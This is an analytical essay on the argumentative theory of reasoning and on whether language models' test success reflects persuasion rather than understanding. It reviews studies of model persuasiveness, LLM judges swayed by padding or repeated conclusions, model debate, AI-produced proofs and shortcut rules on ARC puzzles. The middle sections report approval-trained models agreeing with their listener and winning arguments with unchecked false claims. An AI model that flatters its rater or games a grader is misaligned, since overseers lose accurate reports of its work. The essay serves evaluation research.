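Carbone and colleagues had such a measure. Their 111 Italian students rated two false and two true news stories, then discussed some of them online in groups of three and wrote about the others alone. On a scale from 1 to 6, accuracy on the false stories rose from 3.84 to 4.35 after discussion. After writing alone, it rose only from 3.88 to 4.08, which could be due to chance.

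Disagreement doesn't seem to explain the improvement. Groups whose members had disagreed about a false story did not improve detectably more than groups that had agreed, though only 13 of the 37 groups had agreed. In the four groups where everyone had believed the story, 5 of the 12 members rejected it afterwards. The theory suggests they would have become surer of it, but twelve people are too few to prove much.

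A simpler explanation for the whole result is that talking about a news story makes people suspicious, which would make them more accurate about false stories and less accurate about true ones. Average accuracy on the true stories did fall slightly, from 3.30 to 3.15, but not by enough to rule out chance. Carbone and colleagues note that participants learned more from accurate partners than they were misled by inaccurate ones. Of the 45 participants with a more accurate partner, 30 improved, while only 16 of the 44 with a less accurate partner got worse. But a general rise in suspicion would produce the same pattern. Because the study used only four stories, it is only a reasonable start on questions that proof can't settle.

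### What does the speaker gain?

Dogramaci's main objection concerns myside bias itself. The bias helps a speaker spread the beliefs she already has, and it isn't obvious why that would have been an advantage. She could clearly benefit from getting others to believe whatever is useful to her, but myside bias doesn't help her do that.

Suppose a speaker and a listener disagree about whether it will rain. If they have the same evidence, the speaker is as likely to be wrong as the listener, so on average nobody gains when she wins the argument. If she knows that she has better evidence, she needs no bias to tell him what it is. If she doesn't know whose evidence is better, she will defend her view just as hard when her evidence is worse.

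Mercier answered that when two people disagree, both do best to assume they are right and let listeners sort the true beliefs from the false. Dogramaci isn't persuaded, because people could also find the truth together by becoming less sure as soon as they learned they disagreed, and nobody has shown that this would be slower.

Mercier and Sperber suggest another answer in their book, with a story about two engineers choosing a bridge design. Ella prefers a suspension bridge and Dick a cantilever. Suppose there are 10 points in favour of each design. If both engineers look for all 20, they do 40 searches in total. If each looks only for the 10 that favour his or her own design, they do 20 and then hear the rest from each other.

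This shows why it is efficient to divide the work, but not why people should divide it according to what they already believe. Ella could look for points in favour of Dick's bridge, and he could look for points in favour of hers. Dogramaci adds that the considerations people need in everyday life are usually easy to find, and that when people miss them, myside bias is often the reason. For example, it isn't hard to think of the possibility that there is a vowel behind the 7. He allows that long searches, such as for mathematical proofs, may go better when each person sticks to one idea.

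The weather example may make the objection look stronger than it is. Sarah and Martin are deciding what to do together, and each has something to gain from the outcome. Sarah thinks the Soho flat is better partly because it is closer to her work, so she benefits if Martin accepts her view. When people's opinions about what to do match their interests in this way, a bias towards defending those opinions would have been useful. This explains bias in arguments about flats and shares of meat much better than bias about rain or four cards. Perhaps a habit that is useful in the first kind of argument carries over to the second, but that is a guess. Dogramaci's conclusion that the theory is incomplete as it stands seems fair.

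### Does bias help a group to find the truth?

Even if bias benefits speakers, it might be bad for the group. *Mandevillian vices* (Astola, Bland and Alfano, 2024) reviews several computer simulations of this, in which simple artificial agents exchange arguments or evidence. In some models where all agents are equally biased, a moderate bias leads the group to an accurate consensus faster than no bias would, but a strong bias splits the group into two camps.

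Stubbornness can help because early evidence is sometimes misleading. If the better of two crops does badly in its first season, farmers who follow the evidence closely will give it up. But a few farmers who are reluctant to admit a mistake will plant it again, and everyone can learn from their second harvest.

Real people, however, are not equally biased. In *The Wisdom of the Small Crowd*, Baccini, Christoff and colleagues (2023) gave their agents different degrees of bias. According to Astola and colleagues' summary of the results, discussion generally made a group less likely to reach an accurate consensus, except when the agents who started out right were also the more biased ones. A group could not arrange this without already knowing the answer. Small groups were more likely than large ones to find the truth.

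Astola and colleagues reply that the simulated speakers take turns at random, whereas real debates often have roles. In a criminal court, the lawyers are supposed to be biased and the jury is supposed to be impartial, so the jury hears the best case for each side. This is a good defence of courts, but it helps an evolutionary theory less, because our ancestors presumably argued without a judge, and each of them had to both argue a side and weigh the arguments.

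Another simulation suggests that a shared filter that removes weak arguments could take the jury's place. De Tarlé, Michelini and colleagues (2024), in *An agent-based model of myside bias in scientific debates*, found that bias does less damage when the agents share such a filter, and when each side starts with the same number of supporters. Mercier and Sperber claim that human listeners have roughly this kind of filter. The simulations show that their theory depends much more on good judgement in listeners than on bias in speakers, but they don't refute it.

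### Other functions and the missing fossils

People also reason alone, as when a hunter works out from a broken twig which way an animal went, or a mathematician spends a year on a proof before telling anyone. Mercier and Sperber don't deny that this is useful. They compare reasoning to the human foot, which people use both to walk and to run. The foot's flat posture suits walking better, which is evidence that walking is its main function. In the same way, they argue, reasoning works best in arguments. In Sterelny's summary of their view, people may have begun to reason privately once they could reason with one another.

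Others accept that myside bias has a function but propose a different one. The philosopher Andy Norman argued in *Why We Reason* (2016) that people first exchanged reasons to align their intentions, so that they could act together. This is close to the argumentative theory, and it fits Sarah and Martin rather well. Uwe Peters suggested in *What Is the Function of Confirmation Bias?* (2020) that the bias helps people make their beliefs about one another come true. A teacher who is convinced that a shy pupil is talented will notice her good answers and encourage her, and the pupil may improve as a result. That could explain some bias in beliefs about people, but not bias towards the belief that the ball costs 10 cents, because holding that belief can't make it true. It is also unclear why such a bias should weaken when people judge an argument they think is someone else's.

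Some of what psychologists call confirmation bias may not need a special function to explain it. In Mercier and Sperber's example, a man who remembers putting his keys in his trousers looks for them there without considering the evidence that they are in his jacket. He is relying on a memory that is usually right, not defending a position, and checking every such belief would waste his time.

There is very little direct evidence that reasoning evolved for argument. Mercier and Sperber concede that there can hardly be any archaeological evidence that early humans argued much. Anthropologists have often seen people argue in small traditional societies, which shows that arguing doesn't require schools or courts but is only weak evidence of what happened a hundred thousand years ago. Mercier and Sperber know that critics may call their theory a just-so story, a plausible tale about the past that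 nobody can check. They answer that an ability should show signs of what it evolved to do, and that psychologists can look for those signs today.

This is a reasonable way to test the theory, but not all the evidence counts equally. Researchers had documented myside bias, and Moshman and Geil had published their group results, long before 2011. A theory gets less support from known results it was built to fit than from later results that could have contradicted it. The experiment in which people rejected their own arguments was a test of the second kind, but it supports only a claim about how people reason now. Someone could accept that people judge others' arguments more strictly than their own and still think this difference began as a by-product of something else, such as general distrust of strangers.

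### What a convincing argument is evidence of

The experiments bear on how to read a fluent argument, whether or not Mercier and Sperber are right about the distant past. A skilled speaker who wants to convince people will produce plausible reasons for a false answer almost as readily as for a true one. Persuasion is still connected with truth because listeners often reject bad arguments, but to do this they must know enough to check the reasons and have some motive to look for mistakes. It also helps a great deal if they can answer back. Mercier notes that people now often meet arguments without any chance of discussion, for instance in newspapers, and that discussion works only if the participants have some incentive in common. The people and programs that mark a language model's answers may or may not meet these conditions.

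Many students who have only memorised the proof that √2 is irrational can present it about as fluently as those who understand it, so a fluent presentation is only weak evidence of understanding. A classmate who knows some mathematics can get stronger evidence by asking why the same argument fails for √4, because few students who have only memorised the proof could answer.

A classmate who knows no mathematics would add very little, however hard she argued, and so would one who asked only the questions that every textbook answers. If the students worked on their replies together, an argument that survived would be shown to be good, but this wouldn't show that each student understood it. To find that out, an examiner would have to give each of them a new problem to solve alone, as Trouche, Sander and Mercier did.

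## Whether language models succeed by persuading the marker

A student who bluffs her way through an exam needs a marker who will fall for it. Developers train language models partly on human approval, so a model's high scores invite the same suspicion. Combined with the argumentative theory, the suspicion becomes an argument:

1. Human reasoning evolved mainly to convince other people.
2. Language models learn from text in which people try to convince one another.
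3. Developers then reward the models for answers that people approve of.
4. So a model's success on reasoning tests may show only that it is good at convincing.

In *Where Polanyi Meets Galois*, Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues (2026) offer, as an interpretive conjecture, a version of the view that language models succeed by persuading the marker. They compare language models to the sophists in Plato's *Gorgias*, whose persuasion produces belief without knowledge.

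### How far the analogy holds

Premise 1 is contested, but the argument barely depends on it. Even if human reasoning had evolved for tracking animals, rewarding a model for approval would still encourage whatever wins it. Premise 1 also doesn't imply that human reasoning is just talk, since in Mercier and Sperber's theory people also evolved to weigh arguments.

Premise 2 is true of part of the text. Chuma and colleagues point out that people write down their arguments but rarely the inferences by which they sense that a proof is wrong, so text records more of how people argue than of how they judge arguments. But people also write down many of the faults they find in each other's work, in forum replies, book reviews and corrected homework. Predicting text is also different from persuading a reader. After "b² = 2c²", training raises the probability of "so b is even" because those words came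 next in the text, whether or not any reader finds the step convincing.

Training differs most from natural selection on premise 3. Our ancestors had to go on living with the people they persuaded, and a man who cheated his neighbours with clever arguments would have found them harder to cheat the following year. A rater compares a few answers, picks one and never has to act on it. Training on approval can therefore raise approval more than it raises correctness. However, developers also train models on problems with checkable answers, where no rater has to be convinced.

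A model also starts without a side, whereas Martin argued for the Brooklyn flat because he wanted to live there. An easy way for a model to please a rater is to agree with her. Chuma and colleagues conclude that a model trained on approval tends to argue its listener's side, so it would find reasons for Soho when Sarah asks and for Brooklyn when Martin does. According to the argumentative theory, discussion improves people's views because the other person wants something different. Talking to an agreeable model would be closer to thinking alone, though it would give the person a better supply of reasons for their own view.

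Whether the conclusion follows depends on who marks the test, which the premises don't mention.

| Marker | What earns the mark | Can convincing text raise the score? |
|---|---|---|
| A person who doesn't know the answer | Seeming right | Yes |
| Another language model without the answer | Seeming right to that model | Yes |
| An answer key | Matching the stored answer | No |
| An expert reading a proof | Steps that survive inspection | Only if the expert misses a gap |
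| A proof-checking program | Steps that follow by fixed rules | No |

### People as markers

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared language models with people who persuade competitively or professionally. Participants rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, exchanged typed messages with a person or a model for about 15 minutes, and then rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the policies themselves and did about eight hours of paid research, but the models still moved participants' ratings 4.6 points further. In a separate experiment, a model was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for charity.

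Coaching didn't help the debaters much. Forty-three of them spent about eight hours with a tool that showed what the model would have said in their place, and they still finished 4.1 points behind the model. The gap disappeared only when the researchers limited the model to the debaters' typing speed and to messages of about 50 words, instead of its usual 300 or so.

This suggests that the models won by making more claims. An unrestricted model made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and a restricted one about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Participants seemed largely unable to tell accurate claims from false ones. The share of a partner's claims that were false was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with how much participants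 felt that the partner had lied or made things up.

A marker who can't check an answer is in much the same position as these participants. But the researchers had told the models to persuade, and policy questions have no agreed answers, so the trial doesn't show that models pass reasoning tests by persuading the marker. Five to ten months later, the effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9.

An earlier project, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), is the closest of these experiments to premise 3 because it selected replies directly for persuasion. Researchers trained a second model to predict how much each reply would change someone's mind. At every turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the participant saw the one predicted to persuade most. With openly available models, this made conversations 2.3 points more persuasive, while the share of accurate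 claims fell by 2.2 percentage points. The loss of accuracy looks like a side effect, because when the researchers told a model to use made-up information, it produced more false claims but was no more persuasive.

In the main experiment of *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), people took a quiz for a reward while either a human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to persuade them to choose a particular answer, sometimes a wrong one. Claude was more persuasive than humans who had an incentive to persuade, whether the answer was right or wrong. Its arguments raised people's scores when it defended right answers and lowered them when it defended wrong ones.

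*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a successful persuader must understand the listener, using a game about three policy proposals. Each proposal affects three things, such as the safety of AI and the speed of its development, and the listener knows only five of the nine effects. If she learns all nine, she will choose a proposal that the persuader doesn't want. He has to reveal the facts that favour his proposal and keep quiet about others, so he needs to know what she already knows and what she cares about.

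In one experiment, OpenAI's model o3 tried to persuade a simple program that chose rationally, answered questions truthfully and volunteered nothing. o3 did very well when it could see what the program knew and valued, but no better than chance when it had to find out by asking. People did moderately well in both conditions. Yet when the listeners were human, o3 persuaded them more successfully than human persuaders did, though the difference was statistically clear only when the persuaders could see what the listener knew and valued. o3 dates from 2025 and may simply have been bad at asking questions, and later models may be better. But people were evidently persuaded by something other than a plan built around what they knew.

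### Language models as markers

Developers often leave the marking to another language model, which is cheaper than a person and doesn't tire. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Rambling?*, studied how easily one model can persuade another to change its answer. On factual questions, they counted only cases where the model being persuaded had started with the right answer, so every successful persuasion led it to a wrong one. They also varied what the persuading model sent along with its argument.

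| Added to the persuader's message | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.3% |
| Its own reasoning | 65.8% |
| Meaningless padding of the same length | 62.3% |
| Random tokens of the same length | 61.6% |
| Its conclusion, repeated to the same length | 70.9% |
| Another model's reasoning on the same question | 32.4% |

Padding worked nearly as well as coherent reasoning, and repeating the conclusion worked better. A marker like this would reward a long answer for its length. Content still mattered, since the last row shows that reasoning that didn't fit the persuader's case was worse than none. The models seem to have responded more to a contradiction than to a lack of reasons.

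Models that wrote out their own reasoning before deciding were harder to mislead. On the factual questions, this lowered the persuader's success rate by about 10 percentage points when the persuader showed its reasoning. Real marking also differs from this experiment, because a model that is given the correct answer has much less need to consider anyone's arguments.

### Debate between models

Groups of people do much better than individuals on Wason's cards because members can reject one another's bad arguments. If the argumentative theory applies to argument in general, groups of models might improve in the same way. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, Du and colleagues (2023) had several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. The copies became more accurate on arithmetic and school mathematics.

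A group also gets more attempts at the answer, though, which can help even if its members don't debate. In *Should We Be Going MAD?*, Smit and colleagues (2024) found that debate didn't reliably beat simpler methods, such as asking one model the same question several times and taking the most common answer.

In *Social Reasoning in Machines*, a master's dissertation at the University of Bath, Pecher (2026) blames such inconsistent results on debates between models that are too similar and too cooperative. Pecher tested four different models, ranging from very small to very large, on 100 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions. In each of four rounds, every model answered, criticised the other three and revised its answer. The group's accuracy rose, but not when the critics wrote irrelevant remarks or when each model revised alone. Groups of four identical models didn't improve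 either, whatever the models' size.

This fits the theory's claim that discussion needs disagreement. However, weaker models in a mixed group can also copy better ones, which isn't possible in a group of identical models. Copying alone doesn't easily explain another of Pecher's results, in which four different medium-sized models ended with a higher score than any of them had started with. But variety isn't enough, since four different small models got worse as they debated.

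Pecher also checked the criticisms on ten of the questions by hand. He reports that a right answer followed about 90% of the valid criticisms and 53% of the invalid ones. This difference may arise because models respond to good arguments, but easy questions would also produce it, because the critics and the model they criticise are all likely to get those right.

In the debates, when a majority agreed on a wrong answer, a model that had been right often switched to it. A few times, one model gradually convinced the whole group that another participant was a copy of itself, although the debate record showed otherwise.

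Pecher concludes that the argumentative theory probably applies beyond biology. His experiments are too small to support that, and he had instructed the critics to look for mistakes, which partly explains their vigilance. The models had also learned from human arguments, so imitation could explain any resemblance to how people argue, and we can't learn from their debates why people began to reason. The debates are better evidence about the practical question of whether criticism from a different model helps.

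### Answer keys and proofs

Persuasive writing can't explain a high score on a multiple-choice test marked against an answer key. Suppose the test has 20 questions with four options each, and the pass mark is 14. Someone who writes beautifully but knows nothing has to guess, and will pass about 3 times in 100,000. Memorised answers and shortcuts can still explain a high score.

Marking the working as well as the answer makes a large difference to models' scores. In 2025, reasoning models were already doing well in mathematics competitions with numerical answers. Within hours of the release of that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad problems, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues gave all six to several of these models for *Proof or Bluff?* (2025). The problems require full proofs, and expert markers gave the best model about 25% of the points and the others less than 5% each. The models could often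 find the right number but could prove little, and their fluent text did not fool experts who read it line by line.

That gap closed a few months later, when an experimental OpenAI model scored 35 out of 42 on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*. It solved five of the six problems under competition time limits, without internet access or other tools, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. OpenAI ran the test itself, but three former medallists marked the proofs independently. *Automation Without Understanding* (2026) reports that general-purpose models from both OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard.

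Bluffing is a poor explanation of these scores. Olympiad problems have known solutions, so a marker knows what a proof has to establish and can look for where it fails.

### Unsolved problems

A problem listed as unsolved rules out memorisation only if no one has already solved it. In October 2025, OpenAI staff announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. According to an article reposted on SoylentNews, the model had found the solutions in existing papers that the keeper of the problem list didn't know about.

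The unit distance problem was an open question about how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A 10-by-10 grid with unit spacing has 100 points and 180 such pairs. Erdős showed in 1946 that a better-chosen grid makes the number of pairs grow slightly faster than *n*. He conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, and that the number was at most *n*^(1+o(1)), where o(1) shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced a family of arrangements with at least *n*^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. The construction uses class field towers, a tool from algebraic number theory developed for quite different purposes.

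Nine mathematicians verified the argument and published a companion paper on the same day, *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026). One of them, Noga Alon, calls the solution an outstanding achievement. Another, Timothy Gowers, wrote that he would have recommended it to the field's leading journal without hesitation. In principle, a proof can persuade human markers without being correct, but these mathematicians had good reason to look hard for a mistake, because most experts had believed Erdős's conjecture for eighty years. They also rewrote and simplified the argument, which would be difficult to do if it were persuasive but wrong.

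A second system may have found a similar route. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a program that ran Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro through 15 rounds of exploration with no internet access. Its developers say that the resulting 22-page draft contains the central structure of OpenAI's solution, which the program found independently. But the developers already knew that the conjecture was false, and looking for a counterexample is much easier when one is known to exist.

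*FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) cites the unit-distance result alongside a later counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, from July, and ten further advances that OpenAI published in August. The counterexample, which someone found with one of Anthropic's models, is the clearest case, because nobody has to be convinced by the accompanying text. The conjecture says that if a determinant calculated from the derivatives of a polynomial map is a nonzero constant, then another polynomial map can undo the first. Anyone can check that the proposed map's determinant is a nonzero constant and that two different inputs give the same output, which means no map can undo it. Chuma and colleagues say that a brief calculation is enough to verify the counterexample.

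### OpenAI's October manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant enough. An independent group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted has not endorsed the findings.

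Many of the manuscripts come with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported in late November that about 42% of the main results had one. The rest depend on human readers, who have already found problems. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts after a day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Lean would reject a step that depended on a wrong sign, which a tired reader can easily miss.

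Few people have had time to check much of the rest. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his own field, as Infobae reported in *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a formal check. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he expects some errors, possibly serious, among those without a Lean version.

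Mathematicians' comments on the writing count against the persuasion explanation. One called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Another could not understand a manuscript about one of his favourite problems. If these results hold up, they will do so despite how the model presented them.

A proof checker also has a weakness, because it checks only the statement someone has typed in. Suppose someone wants to prove that √4 is irrational and types, "There are no whole numbers a and b, both even and with no common factor, such that a² = 4b²." Lean will accept a proof of this, because two even numbers always have 2 as a common factor, so no such a and b exist. But the proof doesn't show that √4 is irrational, and in fact √4 is 2, which is rational. A person still has to read the formal statement and decide whether it means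 what the paper claims.

OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for moving fluids, seems to be a less serious case. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a study led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge, which found that the Lean code doesn't match the proof in the paper. Hansen thinks the code does represent a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. The company has also announced a result on Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, but it has kept the 1,147-page proof private. Until outsiders can check that proof, it is evidence of little more than OpenAI's confidence in the result.

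### Plausible steps and a strict marker

Subbarao Kambhampati doubts that such models really reason. In Quanta Magazine, he attributes these successes to how easy mathematics and programming are to check. During training, a model sees many examples of what the steps of a solution look like, along with signals about which solutions worked. It can then imitate such steps and combine them into a plausible result, which someone or something else verifies. He suspects that most of the time the model has not learned the general procedure that the steps appear to follow.

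A strict marker makes guessing more productive because only the successes count, but the guesses have to be good already. Suppose a proof has 50 steps and a model gets each one right half the time. The chance of a complete proof is 0.5^50, or about 1 in 10^15, so thousands of attempts would almost certainly fail. If the model gets each step right 90% of the time, the chance is 0.9^50, or about 1 in 200, and a few hundred attempts will probably produce a proof. Checking steps as it goes can improve these odds, though a valid step can still lead nowhere.

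So the checker explains why the failures disappear, but not how the model guessed right nine times out of ten. Kambhampati's stitching could account for this if most steps in new proofs resemble steps in old ones, as they do in many human proofs. It less easily explains the decision to use class field towers in a problem about points on a plane. The model may have grasped why they would help, or it may have tried many associations until one worked, and the finished proof could read the same either way.

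## Right answers without understanding: memorised items and shortcuts

When two methods give the same answer, a tester can tell them apart only by finding a question for which they give different answers. The best-known example is Clever Hans, a horse exhibited in the early 1900s by Wilhelm von Osten, a retired schoolteacher in Berlin. Hans answered arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof, seven times for 3 plus 4. In 1904 a panel that included the psychologist Carl Stumpf looked for tricks and found none.

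Stumpf's assistant Oskar Pfungst then kept the questions equally hard but varied whether the questioner knew the answer and whether Hans could see the questioner. In some trials, for example, the questioner held up a number without looking at it, and in others Hans wore blinders. Hans was nearly always right when he could see a questioner who knew the answer, and hardly ever right otherwise.

Pfungst found the reason by watching the questioners. They leaned forward slightly to look at the hoof, and when the taps reached the right number, they relaxed and their heads rose very slightly. Hans stopped tapping when he saw this. Von Osten had no idea that he was moving his head. Pfungst could make Hans tap any number by moving his own head at the right moment.

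Hans had learned a difficult skill, but it wasn't arithmetic. The general way to test whether correct answers depend on a cue is to change the suspected cue while keeping the problem the same, or to change the problem while keeping the cue.

Sometimes the ability remains when a test rules out the shortcut. The owners of Rico, a border collie, reported that he knew more than 200 words. Juliane Kaminski and her colleagues had the owner wait with Rico in one room and ask for objects in another, so that nobody could give the answer away by looking at the right one. Rico still fetched 37 out of 40 correctly.

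### Memorised items

A language model may have seen the test questions in its training text, a problem called contamination. Outsiders usually can't check for this directly, because most developers keep their training text private. Even if they had the text, searching for the exact wording of a question would miss a translation or a close paraphrase.

In an altered-item test, the tester changes the details of a known problem and checks whether the answers change as they should. This doesn't require access to the training text. For the two-pipe problem, three test-takers might answer as follows.

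| Problem | Right answer | Has memorised "2 hours" | Multiplies the times and divides by their sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipes fill the tank in 3 and 6 hours | 2 hours | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| Pipes fill the tank in 4 and 12 hours | 3 hours | 2 hours | 3 hours |
| One pipe fills it in 4 hours, another drains it in 12 | 6 hours | 2 hours | 3 hours |

Changing the numbers in a problem can show that a test-taker memorised the answer, but not that they are following memorised steps without understanding them. To detect that, the tester has to change how the quantities depend on one another.

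Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple made both kinds of change in GSM-Symbolic (2024), which is based on a popular set of school arithmetic problems. They turned the problems into templates, so that a computer could fill in new names and numbers. In another version they added a remark that sounds relevant but isn't. One of their problems goes roughly like this:

- Without the remark: Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks twice as many as on Friday. How many does he have?
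- With the remark: the same, except that five of Sunday's kiwis were a bit smaller than average.

The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis, whether or not the problem mentions that five of them are small. Some models subtracted the five and answered 185. Nearly every number in a school problem matters, so using all of them is a shortcut that usually works. Accuracy fell by up to 65% when problems contained irrelevant remarks like the one about size.

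Those models were from 2024, and later ones cope much better with small changes. In Jiang and Zhai's study, rewording the statements about who stands in front of whom hardly affected GPT-5.4 at its highest effort setting, at least for lines of up to 1,024 people. GPT-5-mini, a smaller 2025 model that had little or no room to write out its reasoning, was less consistent. When Jiang and Zhai added irrelevant statements about other people, its answers changed from right to wrong on 14.8% of the problems and from wrong to right on 14.6%. Its average score hardly changed, so comparing only the averages would have missed the effect of the irrelevant statements.

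A fall in the average score can also mislead, because the new items may be harder. Larger numbers, for example, make arithmetic slips more likely even for someone who understands the problem.

### Right grids from the wrong rules

A tester can also ask for the rule behind an answer. This works well with the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, with one grid in each pair showing the result of changing the other. The solver has to work out the rule from these examples and apply it to a new grid. Chollet designed the puzzles to need only basic ideas such as objects, counting and simple geometry, so that practice and specialised knowledge would matter little.

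ConceptARC is a simpler set of such puzzles, grouped by ideas such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) reports early scores of 91% for people and 25% for GPT-4. Two years later that gap had closed. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025), Beger, Yi and colleagues in Melanie Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute gave the 480 test grids to three reasoning models. The models received each grid as rows of numbers, with a number for each colour. They had to produce the finished grid and state the rule they had found.

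The researchers then sorted the rules by hand. Some captured the idea the puzzle's designers had in mind, some fitted all the examples but relied on something else, and some didn't fit the examples.

In one puzzle, the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the objects by size, breaking ties by colour number, and removing the first two. This rule fitted the examples, but the colour numbers are arbitrary labels. On the test, the rule gave the wrong grid.

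In another task, the intended rule is to return the colour in the middle of a row. Claude Sonnet 4 proposed taking the least frequent numbers, sorting them and returning the second smallest. For the row 2, 5, 8, both rules give 5. For the row 5, 2, 8, the intended rule gives 2, but Claude's still gives 5. The two rules happened to agree on the test grid, so Claude got full marks.

| Solver | Correct grids | Share of correct grids with an unintended or incorrect rule |
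|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | about 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | about 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | about 19% |
| People | 73% | about 7% |

(The people's score is lower than the earlier 91% because it counts only first attempts. The models could also run Python code.)

o3 did slightly better than people on the grids, but a larger share of its successes depended on rules that would fail on other puzzles about the same idea. This difference may be smaller than it looks. The researchers couldn't classify about 19% of the rules behind people's correct grids, mostly because the rules were missing or unclear, so the human share of 7% is a minimum. If all of those rules were unintended ones, which is very unlikely, the human share would be 26%, about the same as o3's. People also saw coloured pictures, and they might start sorting too if they were given rows of numbers, but nobody has tested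 this.

However, other evidence supports the same conclusion as the table. People's rules more often mentioned objects, shapes and lines, while the models' rules more often mentioned cells, rows and values. A stated rule might not be the one the model used, but the grids matched the stated rules in over 90% of the cases the researchers checked.

The three models were also inconsistent. Each model attempted 48 test grids three times, and its rule fell into the same class all three times in only about 55% of cases. On some puzzles, o3 found the intended idea in one attempt and a different rule in another, so using a shortcut once does not mean it would always use it.

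### New puzzles and new set-ups

ConceptARC has been public since 2023, so later models may have trained on it. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, built a program that generates new puzzles for the same 16 ideas and checked 1,600 of them by hand. Eight openly available reasoning models averaged 54% accuracy on the old puzzles and 31% on the new ones.

Memorisation could explain some of that gap, but probably not all of it. In the new counting puzzles, for instance, the solver must show the count as coloured stripes laid over the grid, which may be harder than the separate bars in the original. The models also ranked in much the same order on both sets, which would be expected if the new set were just more difficult, but also if the models had all memorised about equally much. Testing a model trained before 2023 would help to settle this, because it couldn't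 have seen either set, so any gap in its scores would have to come from difficulty.

The new set has ten test grids per puzzle, which shows how far a model's rule generalises. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of all grids right. It solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23%.

This result is only partly damning. If the model had had a 63% chance on every grid, it would have solved all ten in about 0.63^10, or 1%, of the puzzles. It solved more than that, so it must have had a reliable method for some puzzles and a poor one for others. The standard is also strict, since a solver who knows the right rule but slips on one grid in twenty would get all ten right only 60% of the time. Mondorf and colleagues also chose fairly small models so that others could repeat the work, so we can infer little from these figures about the strongest systems.

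A rule that fits three examples can easily be wrong, and more examples exclude more of the rules that only happen to fit. Mondorf and colleagues trained a small network from scratch on the three examples in each new puzzle, and it solved all ten test grids in 2% of the puzzles. With 24 examples per puzzle, it did so in 58%.

Beger and colleagues report that reasoning models now score higher than people on Chollet's original puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1. In late 2024, a preview version of o3 scored 76% or 88%, depending on how much computing it used, while the best entry in that year's competition scored about 54%. ARC-AGI-2 has similar puzzles that are meant to be much harder. Early experiments by Beger and colleagues suggest that models have become too closely adapted to the usual number code on both versions, so a high score on either one wouldn't show which rules a model had used.

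ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small games that come without instructions, so a player has to act to find out the goal. The test set-up matters even more here, because the software around the model determines how it sees the screen, what it can keep from earlier moves and which tools it has. A model that loses track of its first twenty moves may fail a game it would otherwise have worked out. A tester needs to give two models the same plain set-up to compare them, but it makes more sense to use the set-up that suits a model best when measuring how much it can do. The same model can get very different scores under the two set-ups, and both scores can be correct.

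ConceptARC shows how large such effects can be. At medium effort, o3 got 77% of the grids right when it received them as numbers and 6% when it received them as pictures. It got 29% with pictures when it could also run Python code.

### When an exam for people misleads about a model

Claude's rule for the middle colour would probably not occur to a person, so people who design tests for humans have no reason to guard against it. Mancoridis and colleagues describe keystones, minimal sets of questions that people answer entirely correctly only if they have the right concept, but these don't guard against such rules either.

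Suppose students have to say which square roots are irrational, and they go wrong in only two ways. Some think all square roots are irrational, and others think only the square roots of primes are.

| Reading of the concept | √2 | √4 | √6 | √9 | √10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| "All of them are irrational" | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| "Only roots of primes are irrational" | yes | no | no | no | no |
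| A reading that no person has | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |

The questions about √4 and √6 form a keystone. Students who think all square roots are irrational get √4 wrong, and those who think only square roots of primes are irrational get √6 wrong. A student who gets both right must have the correct interpretation, so the teacher doesn't need to ask about √9.

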